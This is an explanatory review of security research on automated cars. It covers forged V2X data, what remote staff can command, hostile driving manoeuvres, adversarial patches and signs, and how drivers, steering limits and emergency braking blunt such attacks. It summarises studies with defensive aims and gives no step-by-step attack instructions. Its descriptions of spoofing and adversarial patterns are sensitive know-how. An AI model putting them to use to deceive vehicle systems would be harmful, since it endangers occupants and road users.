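V2X messages carry digital signatures. A trusted authority gives each vehicle a certificate, and receivers use the signature to check that a message came from a certificate holder and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an outsider with only a radio from faking messages from a vehicle that doesn't exist.

A message with a valid signature can still contain false data. *SECREDAS* describes how an intruder can change the data inside a vehicle before its communication unit signs the message, so the unit adds a valid signature to false values. The owner of a vehicle with a valid certificate can do the same, so receivers also need to judge whether a message is plausible.

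Simple checks can catch some false messages. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) covers messages that vehicles use to agree on manoeuvres. An attacker could stop other vehicles from moving by claiming to be wider than the lane, and a limit on the stated width would catch this. A camera could show that a reported vehicle is not there. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) compares a vehicle's reported position with objects that other vehicles have detected, which improved detection and reduced false alarms.

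The car's own sensors are the safest basis for these checks because a remote sender cannot alter their data, but they do not cover areas outside their view, where shared perception is most useful. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues relied only on the victim's view, their method flagged 70% to 78% of false detections but only 24% to 29% of missing objects. These rates include ordinary perception mistakes as well as attacks.

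Once a receiver detects a false message, it can ignore the sender and report the evidence, and the authority can then withdraw the sender's certificate. This protects later victims, but probably comes too late for a car that has already reacted. Majority votes among vehicles are also unreliable, because one attacker can send messages as several invented vehicles, or send false data only to the victim so that no other vehicle can contradict it.

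Attackers could also exploit the process for excluding vehicles. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) warns that false object data could cause others to report an honest vehicle as malicious. If the authority excluded vehicles on weak evidence, an attacker could get honest ones shut out, leaving the victim with fewer sources to compare.

### What remote staff can tell a driverless car to do

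Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to help when the driving software has low confidence in how to proceed. In most cases the staff give advice and the car does the driving. Waymo makes this distinction in *Advice, not control* (2026), and it told a US senator that its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done this only in training. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says its design does not allow remote operation and that a truck follows suggestions only when it can do so safely.

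Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies. Shortly before, a Tesla executive had told Congress that the driving controls sit in a layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Tesla meant that outsiders cannot reach the controls or that a separate system in the car checks each remote command. Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving in China, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

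If the companies' descriptions are accurate, an intruder with the powers of Waymo's or Aurora's staff could give a car bad advice but could not steer it. Blocking the link would probably make a car wait or pull over, since several companies design their cars to stop safely when they lose contact. An intruder with Tesla's remote-driving powers might be able to steer a car off the road at low speed. These limits would no longer apply if a flaw let the intruder move from the link into the car's internal network, as happened in the break-ins through mobile connections.

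Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. Making a car drive off the road with false advice would be harder, because the car's own sensors can detect a kerb or barrier, whereas interpreting a stopped bus requires judgement.

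Delay limits remote driving even without an intruder. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver would often be steering by an outdated view.

### Attackers who only drive

An attacker can also influence an automated car through manoeuvres that look ordinary. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) built a program called Acero to search for such manoeuvres in a driving simulator, described in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. These attacks need only a car, whereas JackZebra, by Sun and colleagues, also uses a screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle.

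Acero's attacker must obey traffic signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. It can use at most 60% of full throttle, brake or steering. Within these rules, Acero tries many possible commands, rewinds the simulation after each one, and keeps the command that brings the victim closest to breaking a safety rule. For lane keeping, Acero measures the victim's distance from the edge of its lane, and the attack succeeds when this distance reaches zero.

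The researchers tested openpilot's lane keeping in a roundabout. The vehicle left its lane in 63 of 500 tests (12.6%) with no other traffic and in 38 of 500 (7.6%) with other traffic and varied weather. In ten of these 101 cases, it then hit a fixed object. Most of the departures were therefore harmless in the simulation, but they might not have been on a narrower or busier road.

In one example, openpilot was following the attacker's car at 36 km/h when the attacker braked, which hid the road ahead for about a second. The attacker then sped up and turned right. openpilot failed to detect the bend, drove straight on over the pavement and hit a concrete wall. A human driver would probably have noticed the bend earlier and remembered it, but openpilot used only a short history of camera images.

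In another case, the attacker cut in on a wet highway where the sun's reflection had dazzled the camera. openpilot steered left and hit the barrier at high speed. The researchers classed this as a failure to follow the car ahead, so it is not among the 101 lane departures. Their summary lists all 118 failures of that type as collisions with another vehicle, although this car hit a barrier. The study therefore shows that hostile driving can force a simulated car off the road, but not reliably how often this happens.

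Autoware, a Level 4 system, never entered a forbidden area such as a pavement in 1,000 tests. Song and colleagues attribute this to its route, which it computes before departure and does not change for other traffic. This protected it from being lured off the road, but it still hit vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects in other tests.

The manoeuvres often failed when conditions changed. When the researchers replayed examples of the openpilot attacks in 14 kinds of weather, they worked in 37% of cases on average. With errors of up to 5% in the attacker's driving, they worked about a quarter of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because a failed attempt looks like normal driving. However, the attacker must know which software the victim's vehicle uses. The tested version of openpilot dates from 2021.

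Ordinary drivers can cause the same problem by accident. Song and colleagues cite a real incident in which a vehicle passed a Tesla on the left, Autopilot steered the car off the road, and the Tesla's driver had to intervene. Nothing suggested that the other driver meant harm.

Later work has looked for better ways to find such weaknesses. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) search for manoeuvres that break a formally stated safety rule, and Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) train an attacking driver by trial and error. Developers can use the same tools to find and fix faults before release. In one of Acero's collisions, Autoware failed to slow down because a parameter was set wrongly, and correcting it stopped the attack. The lane departures are harder to fix because all came from a blocked view or a perception error. Extra cameras would make the view harder to block,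 and a map or a longer memory of the road would help the car follow a bend it cannot see.

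## What drivers, steering limits and emergency braking can still prevent

A car that steers by a false lane, position or path may still avoid a crash if its driver takes over in time, a limit stops the software from steering too hard, or automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops the car first. Most attack studies leave out these protections. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, included them and measured how many accidents each one prevented.

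### openpilot with its protections switched on

Chen and colleagues connected openpilot 0.9.7 to the driving simulator MetaDrive. In every run the car cruised at 50 mph on a dry highway and caught up with a slower car. They took their six scenarios from a US government list of situations that often precede crashes. In four of them, the car ahead held a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or braked suddenly to a stop. In the other two, a third car cut in, or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes.

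The researchers altered the output of openpilot's network directly, by amounts based on earlier patch studies, rather than putting patches in the simulation. One attack changed the curvature of openpilot's planned path, another made the car ahead seem further away, and a mixed attack did both. The results therefore describe what happens after a deception has worked, and don't measure how often a printed patch would work.

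The simulated driver reacted after a fixed delay, normally 2.5 seconds. After a collision warning or an unexpected acceleration, the driver braked hard. After a lane departure warning, or when the car came within half a metre of the line, the driver steered back to the lane centre. The researchers also copied openpilot's command checks, which block commands outside a fixed range, such as braking harder than 3.5 m/s². They tested AEB both with the distance data that the attack could falsify and with an independent sensor.

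The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented, with each figure based on about 120 runs. An accident here means either hitting another vehicle or leaving the lane, so the study does not show how many cars would have left the road.

| Protection | Curvature attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Driver | 48% | 69% |
| AEB with independent sensor | 41% | 42% |
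| Driver and command checks | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, checks and AEB on falsifiable data | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with independent sensor | 53% | 52% |
| Trained backup controller | 40% | 23% |

Every unprotected run under the curvature attack ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. The full set of protections prevented 53% of these accidents, and the driver alone prevented 48%. That is a difference of six runs in 120, which could easily be due to chance.

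The backup controller in the last row is a small network that took over when its own steering and acceleration differed too much from openpilot's. It did worse than the driver even though the researchers gave it correct sensor data. When they falsified only the distance to the car ahead, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs.

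### Why one second of attention matters so much

The driver's success depended strongly on reaction time. Against the curvature attack, a driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. More than half of that drop had occurred by 1.5 seconds, where the rate was 56%. Between 1.5 and 3.0 seconds, the rate fluctuated between 48% and 58%. The sharp early drop fits the earlier estimate that a car under attack can reach a highway lane line in about a second.

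It is surprising that a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react prevented anything. If the reaction time starts when the car is half a metre from the line, the car must drift at less than 0.2 metres per second to still be in its lane when the driver acts. One partial explanation is that the driver also braked in 30% of these runs. Another may be that the simulated driver sometimes began to react before the attack took effect, since openpilot came within half a metre of the line in four of the six scenarios even without an attack.

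The simulated driver also had a working lane departure warning, because the attack changed the desired path but not the detected lane lines. In the Dirty Road Patch test with a real Camry, that warning never sounded. A real driver can see the road and feel the car swerve without any warning, but only if they are paying attention.

### How well people supervise

Simulator studies have measured how drivers react to silent steering faults, but good measurements from real roads still seem to be lacking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* has the largest recent collection of real takeovers, with 16,446 by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. It reviews 6,206 that happened while the car was simply keeping its lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged.

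That is mildly encouraging, because a deceived car is unlikely to prompt the driver to take over. However, the study measures time from the moment the system disengaged, so it doesn't measure how long drivers took to notice a problem. It also leaves out all cases where the driver should have taken over and did not.

The danger also continued after drivers took over. In 2,031 of the reviewed cases, the car was closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about another 1.2 seconds. A steering correction has a similar delay.

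The dashboard often gives drivers no warning of poor lane detection. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, compared the lane-detection displays of 13 production car models with a separate vision system that observed the same road. They estimate that the displays indicated a problem in only 47% of the seconds when lane markings were hard to detect. When the driver was not steering and the display showed a detected lane despite the vision system's low confidence, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two sources agreed. These were ordinary drives, but the display could easily fail to warn of an attack too.

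NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by US accident investigators, describes two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered. One driver was looking at the infotainment screen. The other was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. Ford's driver monitoring system reset its distraction timer after brief glances at the road, and it could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

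Europe and many other countries apply vehicle rules written by UNECE, a UN commission. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a Level 2 car to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and to issue a stronger warning within another three seconds. These warnings are a sensible defence against habitual inattention, but they can do little against a sudden swerve, which may be over before the first warning.

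### When braking keeps a car in its lane

AEB detects potential collisions ahead and has no lane-keeping function, yet on its own it prevented about 41% of accidents under the curvature attack. Chen and colleagues explain that the attacked car also accelerated towards the car in front, which triggered AEB and stopped the attacked car before it left its lane.

The benefit therefore depended on having a car in front, as every scenario did. On an empty road, AEB would have had nothing to react to, so the 41% and 53% figures do not apply to a lone car drifting towards the edge.

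Braking can limit the sideways movement because a wrong steering angle does less harm when the car covers less distance. Suppose that the steering error stays constant and causes a sideways acceleration a at the starting speed v. If the car brakes at a rate b until it stops, it ends up off its path by about

a × v² / (8b²)

At 50 mph with a steering error of 1 m/s², emergency braking at 8 m/s² limits the deviation to roughly one metre. The car would cross a highway lane line but stay on a road with a 1.2-metre shoulder. Braking at 4 m/s² allows a deviation of almost four metres, so a car that brakes gently must also correct its steering.

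Drivers sometimes prevented more accidents alone than in combination with other protections. Against the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, command checks and automatic emergency braking (AEB) together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AEB, which had the highest priority in the simulation and overrode the driver, although it was worse than the driver at preventing lane departures.

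That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate had already fallen to 38% with the driver and command checks but no AEB, and adding AEB raised it again. The researchers did not test the driver with AEB but without the checks, so the cause of the drop remains unclear. The checks may have interfered with the driver's commands, but they made almost no difference against the curvature attack. The conflict may also be weaker in a real car, where AEB controls the brakes and the driver can still steer.

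The protections failed much more often on slippery roads. Together, the driver, the checks and AEB using falsifiable data prevented between 44% and 47% of curvature attacks until the simulated road had lost half its grip. With only a quarter of the grip left, as on ice, they prevented 18%. If tyres can manage about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration on a dry road, a quarter of that is 2 m/s², and taking a bend with a radius of 250 metres at 50 mph uses all of it. Even a driver who noticed the attack at once would have almost no grip left for a correction.

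### What emergency braking can detect

openpilot had trouble with vehicles ahead even without an attack. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 12 of 120 normal runs ended in an accident, ten of them when the car in front stopped suddenly. On real roads, NHTSA is investigating five crashes in which cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles, as Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports. The investigation has not established a defect.

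When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, AEB prevented every accident if it used an independent sensor and 19% of accidents if it used the falsified data. But a second sensor helps only if the car acts on what it detects.

In one of the Ford crashes, the combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar alone, since the camera had detected no threat. The Ford did not brake. NTSB explains that fixed objects such as bridges can register on radar as obstacles, so manufacturers might not let radar alone trigger hard braking. In a car designed this way, an attack that stops the camera from detecting a vehicle might also disable AEB.

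Nearly all new US passenger vehicles now have AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it. A stricter federal standard will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, including at night. The deadline is September 2029, but Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that NHTSA has proposed moving it to September 2031.

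Even the stricter standard does little about road departure. Its tests cover braking for vehicles ahead and pedestrians, but a car that leaves the road is more likely to hit a tree, a barrier or a ditch. The NTSB also found that Ford let drivers switch AEB off while using hands-free driving, so some will not have it.

### Limits on how hard the car may steer

Steering limits apply from the start of an attack, whether or not anyone notices it. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements for openpilot. The driver must always be able to retake control at once by braking or pressing the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. At its steering limit, openpilot can still move the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. On a highway, a driver who takes one second to react would be too late to keep the car off the lane line.

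For cars, the UN regulation for Level 2 keeps the 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration in normal lane keeping, and also limits how quickly that acceleration can build up, to an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second. (The international lane-keeping standard that comma.ai follows gives the same two values as examples, according to iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*.) If the acceleration builds up at a constant rate j, the car moves sideways in the first t seconds by

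j × t³ / 6

At 5 m/s³, the vehicle takes 0.6 seconds to reach the full 3 m/s² and moves 18 centimetres in that time. It touches a highway lane line after about 0.98 seconds, rather than the 0.70 it would take if the full acceleration applied at once. It reaches the edge of a 1.2-metre shoulder after about 1.43 seconds rather than 1.14. The second limit gives the driver nearly 0.3 seconds more to react, which is valuable because prevention fell so much as reaction time rose from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

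UNECE also requires that a driver with a realistic reaction time be able to control the system's actions, including those caused by failures. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Lane centring must not suppress AEB, but it may suppress emergency steering assistance where the rules for that function allow it. A car could then lack the function that might steer it back from the edge of its lane.

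These limits are not universal. The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems, so manufacturers there set their own limits. An intruder on the CAN bus may also be able to bypass a limit, and a limit cannot help when an attacker deceives a car into going straight on in a bend.

### Why the limits are not stricter

A much lower limit on lateral acceleration would give drivers more time, but the car could no longer follow ordinary roads. A limit of 0.24 m/s² would keep the car from reaching a highway lane line for 2.5 seconds. At 65 mph, however, the tightest bend it could follow would have a radius of about 3.5 kilometres, compared with about 280 metres under a limit of 3 m/s².

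Some manufacturers' representatives have found 3 m/s² too restrictive. A 2020 proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) would have let lane-keeping systems exceed the limit by up to 40% for two seconds when a bend tightened unexpectedly. The Netherlands opposed the proposal, and its sponsors withdrew it. UN Regulation 171 now permits more than 3 m/s² if the car shows the driver why, stays within the speed limit, remains controllable and is not warning the driver about inattention. Tying the exception to driver attention is sensible, but it relies on the driver monitoring system to detect inattention correctly.

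Swerving is a harder case. To move two metres aside and straighten up again, a car with a limit on sideways acceleration a needs at least

2 × √(2 / a) seconds

At 65 mph, this takes about 47 metres of road with a limit of 3 m/s² and 33 metres with a limit of 6 m/s². The stricter limit could therefore stop the vehicle from avoiding an obstacle that appeared 40 metres ahead.

UN rules partly address this by treating emergency steering as a separate function, which a UNECE (2018) amendment defines as steering for a limited time when the car detects a possible collision. Lane centring can then keep its strict limit, and the car can steer hard only when it detects an obstacle. Attackers can fake obstacles, so the car should confirm the danger with more than one sensor before it swerves, especially at Level 4, where there is no driver to correct a false alarm.

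Better-designed limits can avoid some of the trade-off. Sideways acceleration depends strongly on speed, so a fixed limit on the steering angle is either too loose on a highway or too tight in a car park. *openpilot 0.9.9*, released after the version Chen and colleagues tested, introduced limits for one group of cars that keep the maximum sideways acceleration, and how quickly it can build up, consistent at all speeds.

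### Stopping when nobody takes over

Under UN Regulation 171, a Level 2 car whose driver does not respond must begin to stop itself no later than ten seconds after the first escalated warning. This can be 18 seconds after the driver looks away, and a car at 65 mph travels more than half a kilometre in that time. On a highway, a car that can change lanes by itself should try to reach a slower lane or an emergency lane. The procedure is much better suited to a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill than to an attack.

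Driverless cars have to manage the whole response themselves. The first global rules for them require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor it after sale (UN News, 2026). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that may ask a person to take over from those that never do. If that person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state called a "mitigated risk condition".

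The car can make such a stop only if it detects the danger. A broken sensor may stop sending data, which is easy to detect, but a spoofed one keeps sending plausible data, so the safe stop depends on a cross-check such as LD³, the lane-line check.

Stopping in the lane is usually better than leaving the road at speed, but on a fast road it exposes the occupants to the traffic behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two deadly US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. The Ford crashes involved the same danger, as both Fords hit stationary vehicles that their systems failed to brake for.

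## Do the attacks work on production cars and public roads?

Many attacks never begin to move the car, so drivers, steering limits and emergency braking don't come into play. A driving system is a chain of programs, and an error in the first one can shrink or vanish before it reaches the wheels. A published success rate of 70% may describe only how often a network misread an image in a test without a car.

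### How a car can absorb a wrong reading

Tracking is one reason. When a detector finds an object in several frames in a row, tracking software starts to follow it, and drops it only after several misses in a row. Suppose that the detector misses the object in a share p of frames and that the tracker gives up after R consecutive misses. If frames were independent, the chance that R given frames would all be misses is

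p^R

If the detector has a 70% chance of missing an object in each frame, and the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is about 12%. That is enough for the tracker in Baidu's Apollo to drop the object. For a tracker that requires 40 misses in a row, the chance is practically zero. Real misses cluster at certain distances, so the true chance can be much higher.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a car runs a stop sign when a pattern printed on the sign hides it from the car's detector. They printed signs with published patterns of this kind, filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and ran four detectors on the video. They then used the measured detection rates in a driving simulator, where a car with tracking, planning and control software approached a stop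 sign at 25 to 35 mph. The most effective pattern hid the sign 71% of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign with any of the five combinations of pattern and detector.

The 71% also overstates the attack's effect, because it averages results over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest the detector could not find even an unaltered sign. By the same calculation, the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time. At closer range, where the car had to decide whether to brake, the detectors still found the altered signs often enough for the tracker to keep following them.

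The researchers then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances that matter for braking. This raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the stop sign from zero to around 70% on average. In a further test at 35 mph with several tracking and braking settings, one of the original patterns succeeded in 18% of runs on average, but never when the car could brake hard. Patterned T-shirts that hide a pedestrian led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign. Tracking therefore makes these attacks harder but does not reliably prevent them.

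A patch that misleads a driving network can still fail to steer the car, because other software often processes the network's output first. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three research driving systems in a simulator, trying to stop the car or steer it out of its lane. Patches that stopped the car often worked across systems, but steering attacks needed more tailoring to each one. Two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, output a short path, which a separate controller turns into steering. If the path points too far away from the next satellite-navigation waypoint on the route, the car steers towards the waypoint instead.

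The waypoint rule depends on an accurate satellite position, and it may not stop an attacker who can adapt. Sun and colleagues diverted TCP in most of their simulated attempts, although the version of TCP they tested may not have used the same rule.

*Off the Rails* (2026) compares digital and physical attacks on four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best one, with no separate safety check on the choice. The researchers either altered the camera's pixels directly or digitally added a patch to another vehicle in the picture. The table shows how often the chosen path left the drivable area before and during each attack.

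| Planner | Altered pixels | Simulated patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2.0% → 32.0% | 1.9% → 1.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 3.5% → 60.4% | 1.2% → 2.1% |
| GTRS-AUG | 0.4% → 47.9% | 0.4% → 1.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 1.0% → 10.5% | 1.2% → 1.5% |

Altering pixels requires access to the camera feed. The patch, which is closer to what an outsider could do, barely changed the off-road rate. It mainly raised the collision rate, from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive. By the study's broader "attack success rate", even a random pattern succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. All the tests used recorded drives, so no car followed the resulting paths.

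The stop-sign results are only mildly reassuring about attacks on lane-keeping and localisation. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a misread sign or a wrong prediction about another vehicle causes a crash only in carefully chosen situations, whereas an error in the car's own position can steer it off the road directly. A false lane can have a similar effect, and Sato and colleagues' road patch had already succeeded in closed-loop simulation.

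### Altered signs on four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. For years it was hard to tell whether that result was typical, because hardly anyone tested more than one model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not name the cars, but chose them from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. They tried three published ways to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they computed the patterns for two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

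This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, and the team ran each one three times. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs on the same car, the attack hid the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested how well the patterns carried over between research detectors. One method had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

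Part of the explanation seems to be memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If each of n chances is independent and the attack works with probability q, the success rates are

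hiding a sign: qⁿ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With five chances and a q of 50%, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. The 6.7% figure comes from tests that covered only hiding, so it doesn't show that fake signs would rarely work.

Hiding a sign may also be easier in traffic than the tests suggest. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its camera had many more chances to detect the sign. The researchers judged success by the dashboard display and did not test whether the car would have braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023, but this figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

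These are still the best multi-car measurements among the studies discussed here. Takami Sato, who led the work on the road patch, co-authored both stop-sign studies, so the low numbers do not come from people inclined to dismiss such attacks. The results do not transfer easily to steering, because a car can safely store a stop sign's location but has to keep detecting the lane as it drives.

### Small robots and an Audi that did not follow the false path

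*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measured the effects of attacks on a small, physical wheeled robot that followed a track using one camera. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving and eight under attack, and the researchers repeated each attack ten times.

The researchers measured how far the steering command differed from normal, on the robot's own scale. The average difference was 0.018 without an attack, 0.27 with false lane lines from a projector, 0.42 when software altered the camera images, and 0.72 when software replaced the network's output. The 0.72 figure varied so much between runs that the study does not mark it as statistically significant.

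Projected lines can therefore disturb the steering of a physical vehicle, as they did on a Tesla. But the study did not measure the robot's path, so its results don't show how often the robot left its lane. All the attacks except the projection relied on the attacker already having access to the robot's software. The strongest image attack also overloaded the computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so slow processing may account for some of its effect.

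The robot's results also can't simply be scaled up to a production car, because the robot moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second. A given steering angle produces about 210 times as much sideways acceleration at 29 metres per second as at 2, and production cars limit their steering for that reason. The robot had no second sensor, map or defence that might have contradicted the camera.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 at three junctions in Germany. The attacks moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres, but the predictions never controlled the car. An attacker would also first have to deceive or bypass the sensors, because the attacks changed the numbers that describe the road and traffic inside the software.

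### How much of the research reaches a real car

Realistic tests are rare. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* examined 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines several sensors. FusionRipper, the satellite-spoofing attack on Apollo's filter, is one of the exceptions.

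According to the review, the research systems can also be too simple. Apollo has a prediction network that earlier researchers had fooled, but it uses that network only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack on the network could therefore succeed in the laboratory but make no difference in most traffic. However, tracking and prediction can also enlarge an error, so a more complete system is not always safer.

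*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* covers 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. It states that only 15 include real-world tests, although its table seems to list such tests for more than 15. Neither count measures closed-loop testing, in which the system's output steers the vehicle, because a team can film a patch on a real street without using the result to steer anything, or run a closed-loop test entirely in simulation.

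The difference is clearest in the physical tests themselves:

| Test | False input | What it steered |
|---|---|---|
| Keen Lab's stickers | Stickers on the road | A Tesla |
| Nassi and colleagues' false lines | Light from a projector | A Tesla |
| Sato and colleagues' road patch | Recorded network output | A Toyota Camry at about 28 mph |
| *The Ghost Navigator* | Positions changed in software | A test vehicle at up to 4 m/s |
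| *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* | Mostly software, one projection | A small robot at 1–2 m/s |
| Wang and colleagues, production cars | Printed signs | Nothing; they read the display |
| Mohan and colleagues | Numbers changed in software | Nothing |

Only the two Tesla tests fed a false input from outside the car to a production system that used it to steer. Both used software from 2020 or earlier, and the sticker test took place on a road without lane lines. So sensor attacks have worked on a production car under favourable conditions, but these tests do not show that they work on current cars in ordinary traffic. The evidence for attacks through the internal network is stronger, because researchers remotely turned the steering wheel of a moving Nissan Leaf.

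### Are the attacks practical?

Sceptics can point to the effort these attacks take. An attacker who spoofs satellite signals has to follow the victim and know its position to within centimetres, and the work on the Leaf took more than a year. Someone who just wants to cause a crash has easier methods that work on any car.

Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that a remote intruder would probably have to defeat several layers of security, and even then could not drive the car as a person can. It describes data theft and the shutdown of whole fleets as more realistic threats. Its main example is a Norwegian investigation, which found that manufacturers of Chinese-built electric buses had kept remote access to some systems through a mobile connection. Officials worried that someone might disable the buses rather than drive them away.

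That ranking of the risks is sensible, but the article presents no tests, and the Leaf is a counterexample to its claim that modern vehicles "simply aren't designed" in a way that would let a hacker steer them.

The main reason to take the attacks seriously is that they can be repeated. Cars of the same model often run the same software, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in thousands. The two successful sign attacks worked every time on the vulnerable car, even though the researchers had never seen its software. An attacker who does not care which car is affected can also accept a low success rate. If an attack had an independent 1% chance of working on each passing car, it would have about an 87% chance of affecting at least one of 200 cars.

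Attacks also improve. Wang and colleagues found that previously published stop-sign patterns had no effect on the simulated car, but they then developed patterns that usually worked. Projected lines leave no trace, so repeat attacks are harder to prevent.

Defenders also benefit from cars of the same model sharing software, because one update can fix them all. An update can even weaken an attack it wasn't designed to stop, as happened with the road-patch attack on openpilot.

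The sceptics seem right that a lone attacker with a particular victim in mind would rarely have a reason to choose such a difficult method. But their argument is a poor basis for a manufacturer's decisions, because a manufacturer has to consider every copy of its software, and a method that takes experts a year to develop may take much less effort to reuse.

### Has it happened on a public road?

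Research on attacks cannot show whether a malicious outsider has ever made an automated car leave the road. Both reviews searched academic databases, which would not include an unpublished crime. Most of the other available statements cover only particular flaws or one type of attack. Tesla and Fiat Chrysler said they knew of no customers harmed through the flaws that researchers had exposed. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no reports of real-world data poisoning up to 2024. André Weimerskirch said more broadly that confirmed security incidents were mostly theft and chip tuning, but this does not rule out an attack that forced a car off the road.

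None of these sources identifies a confirmed case. This suggests that such attacks are rare or that people seldom recognise them, but it does not prove that none has occurred. A proper search would have to cover police files, insurance claims, court records and crash reports in several countries.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* cites 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total does not show whether anyone caused any of the crashes on purpose.

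Several kinds of real event are easy to confuse with a malicious road departure:

- In demonstrations such as the Jeep and Leaf break-ins, researchers attacked cars to expose flaws.
- Thieves may break into the same internal network, but they want the car intact.
- Vandals can damage or block a driverless car without deceiving its software.
- Satellite jamming, like the interference that Finnish researchers observed in eastern Estonia, can affect every receiver in an area. An ordinary car may then show the wrong position on its navigation screen, but its driver still does the steering.
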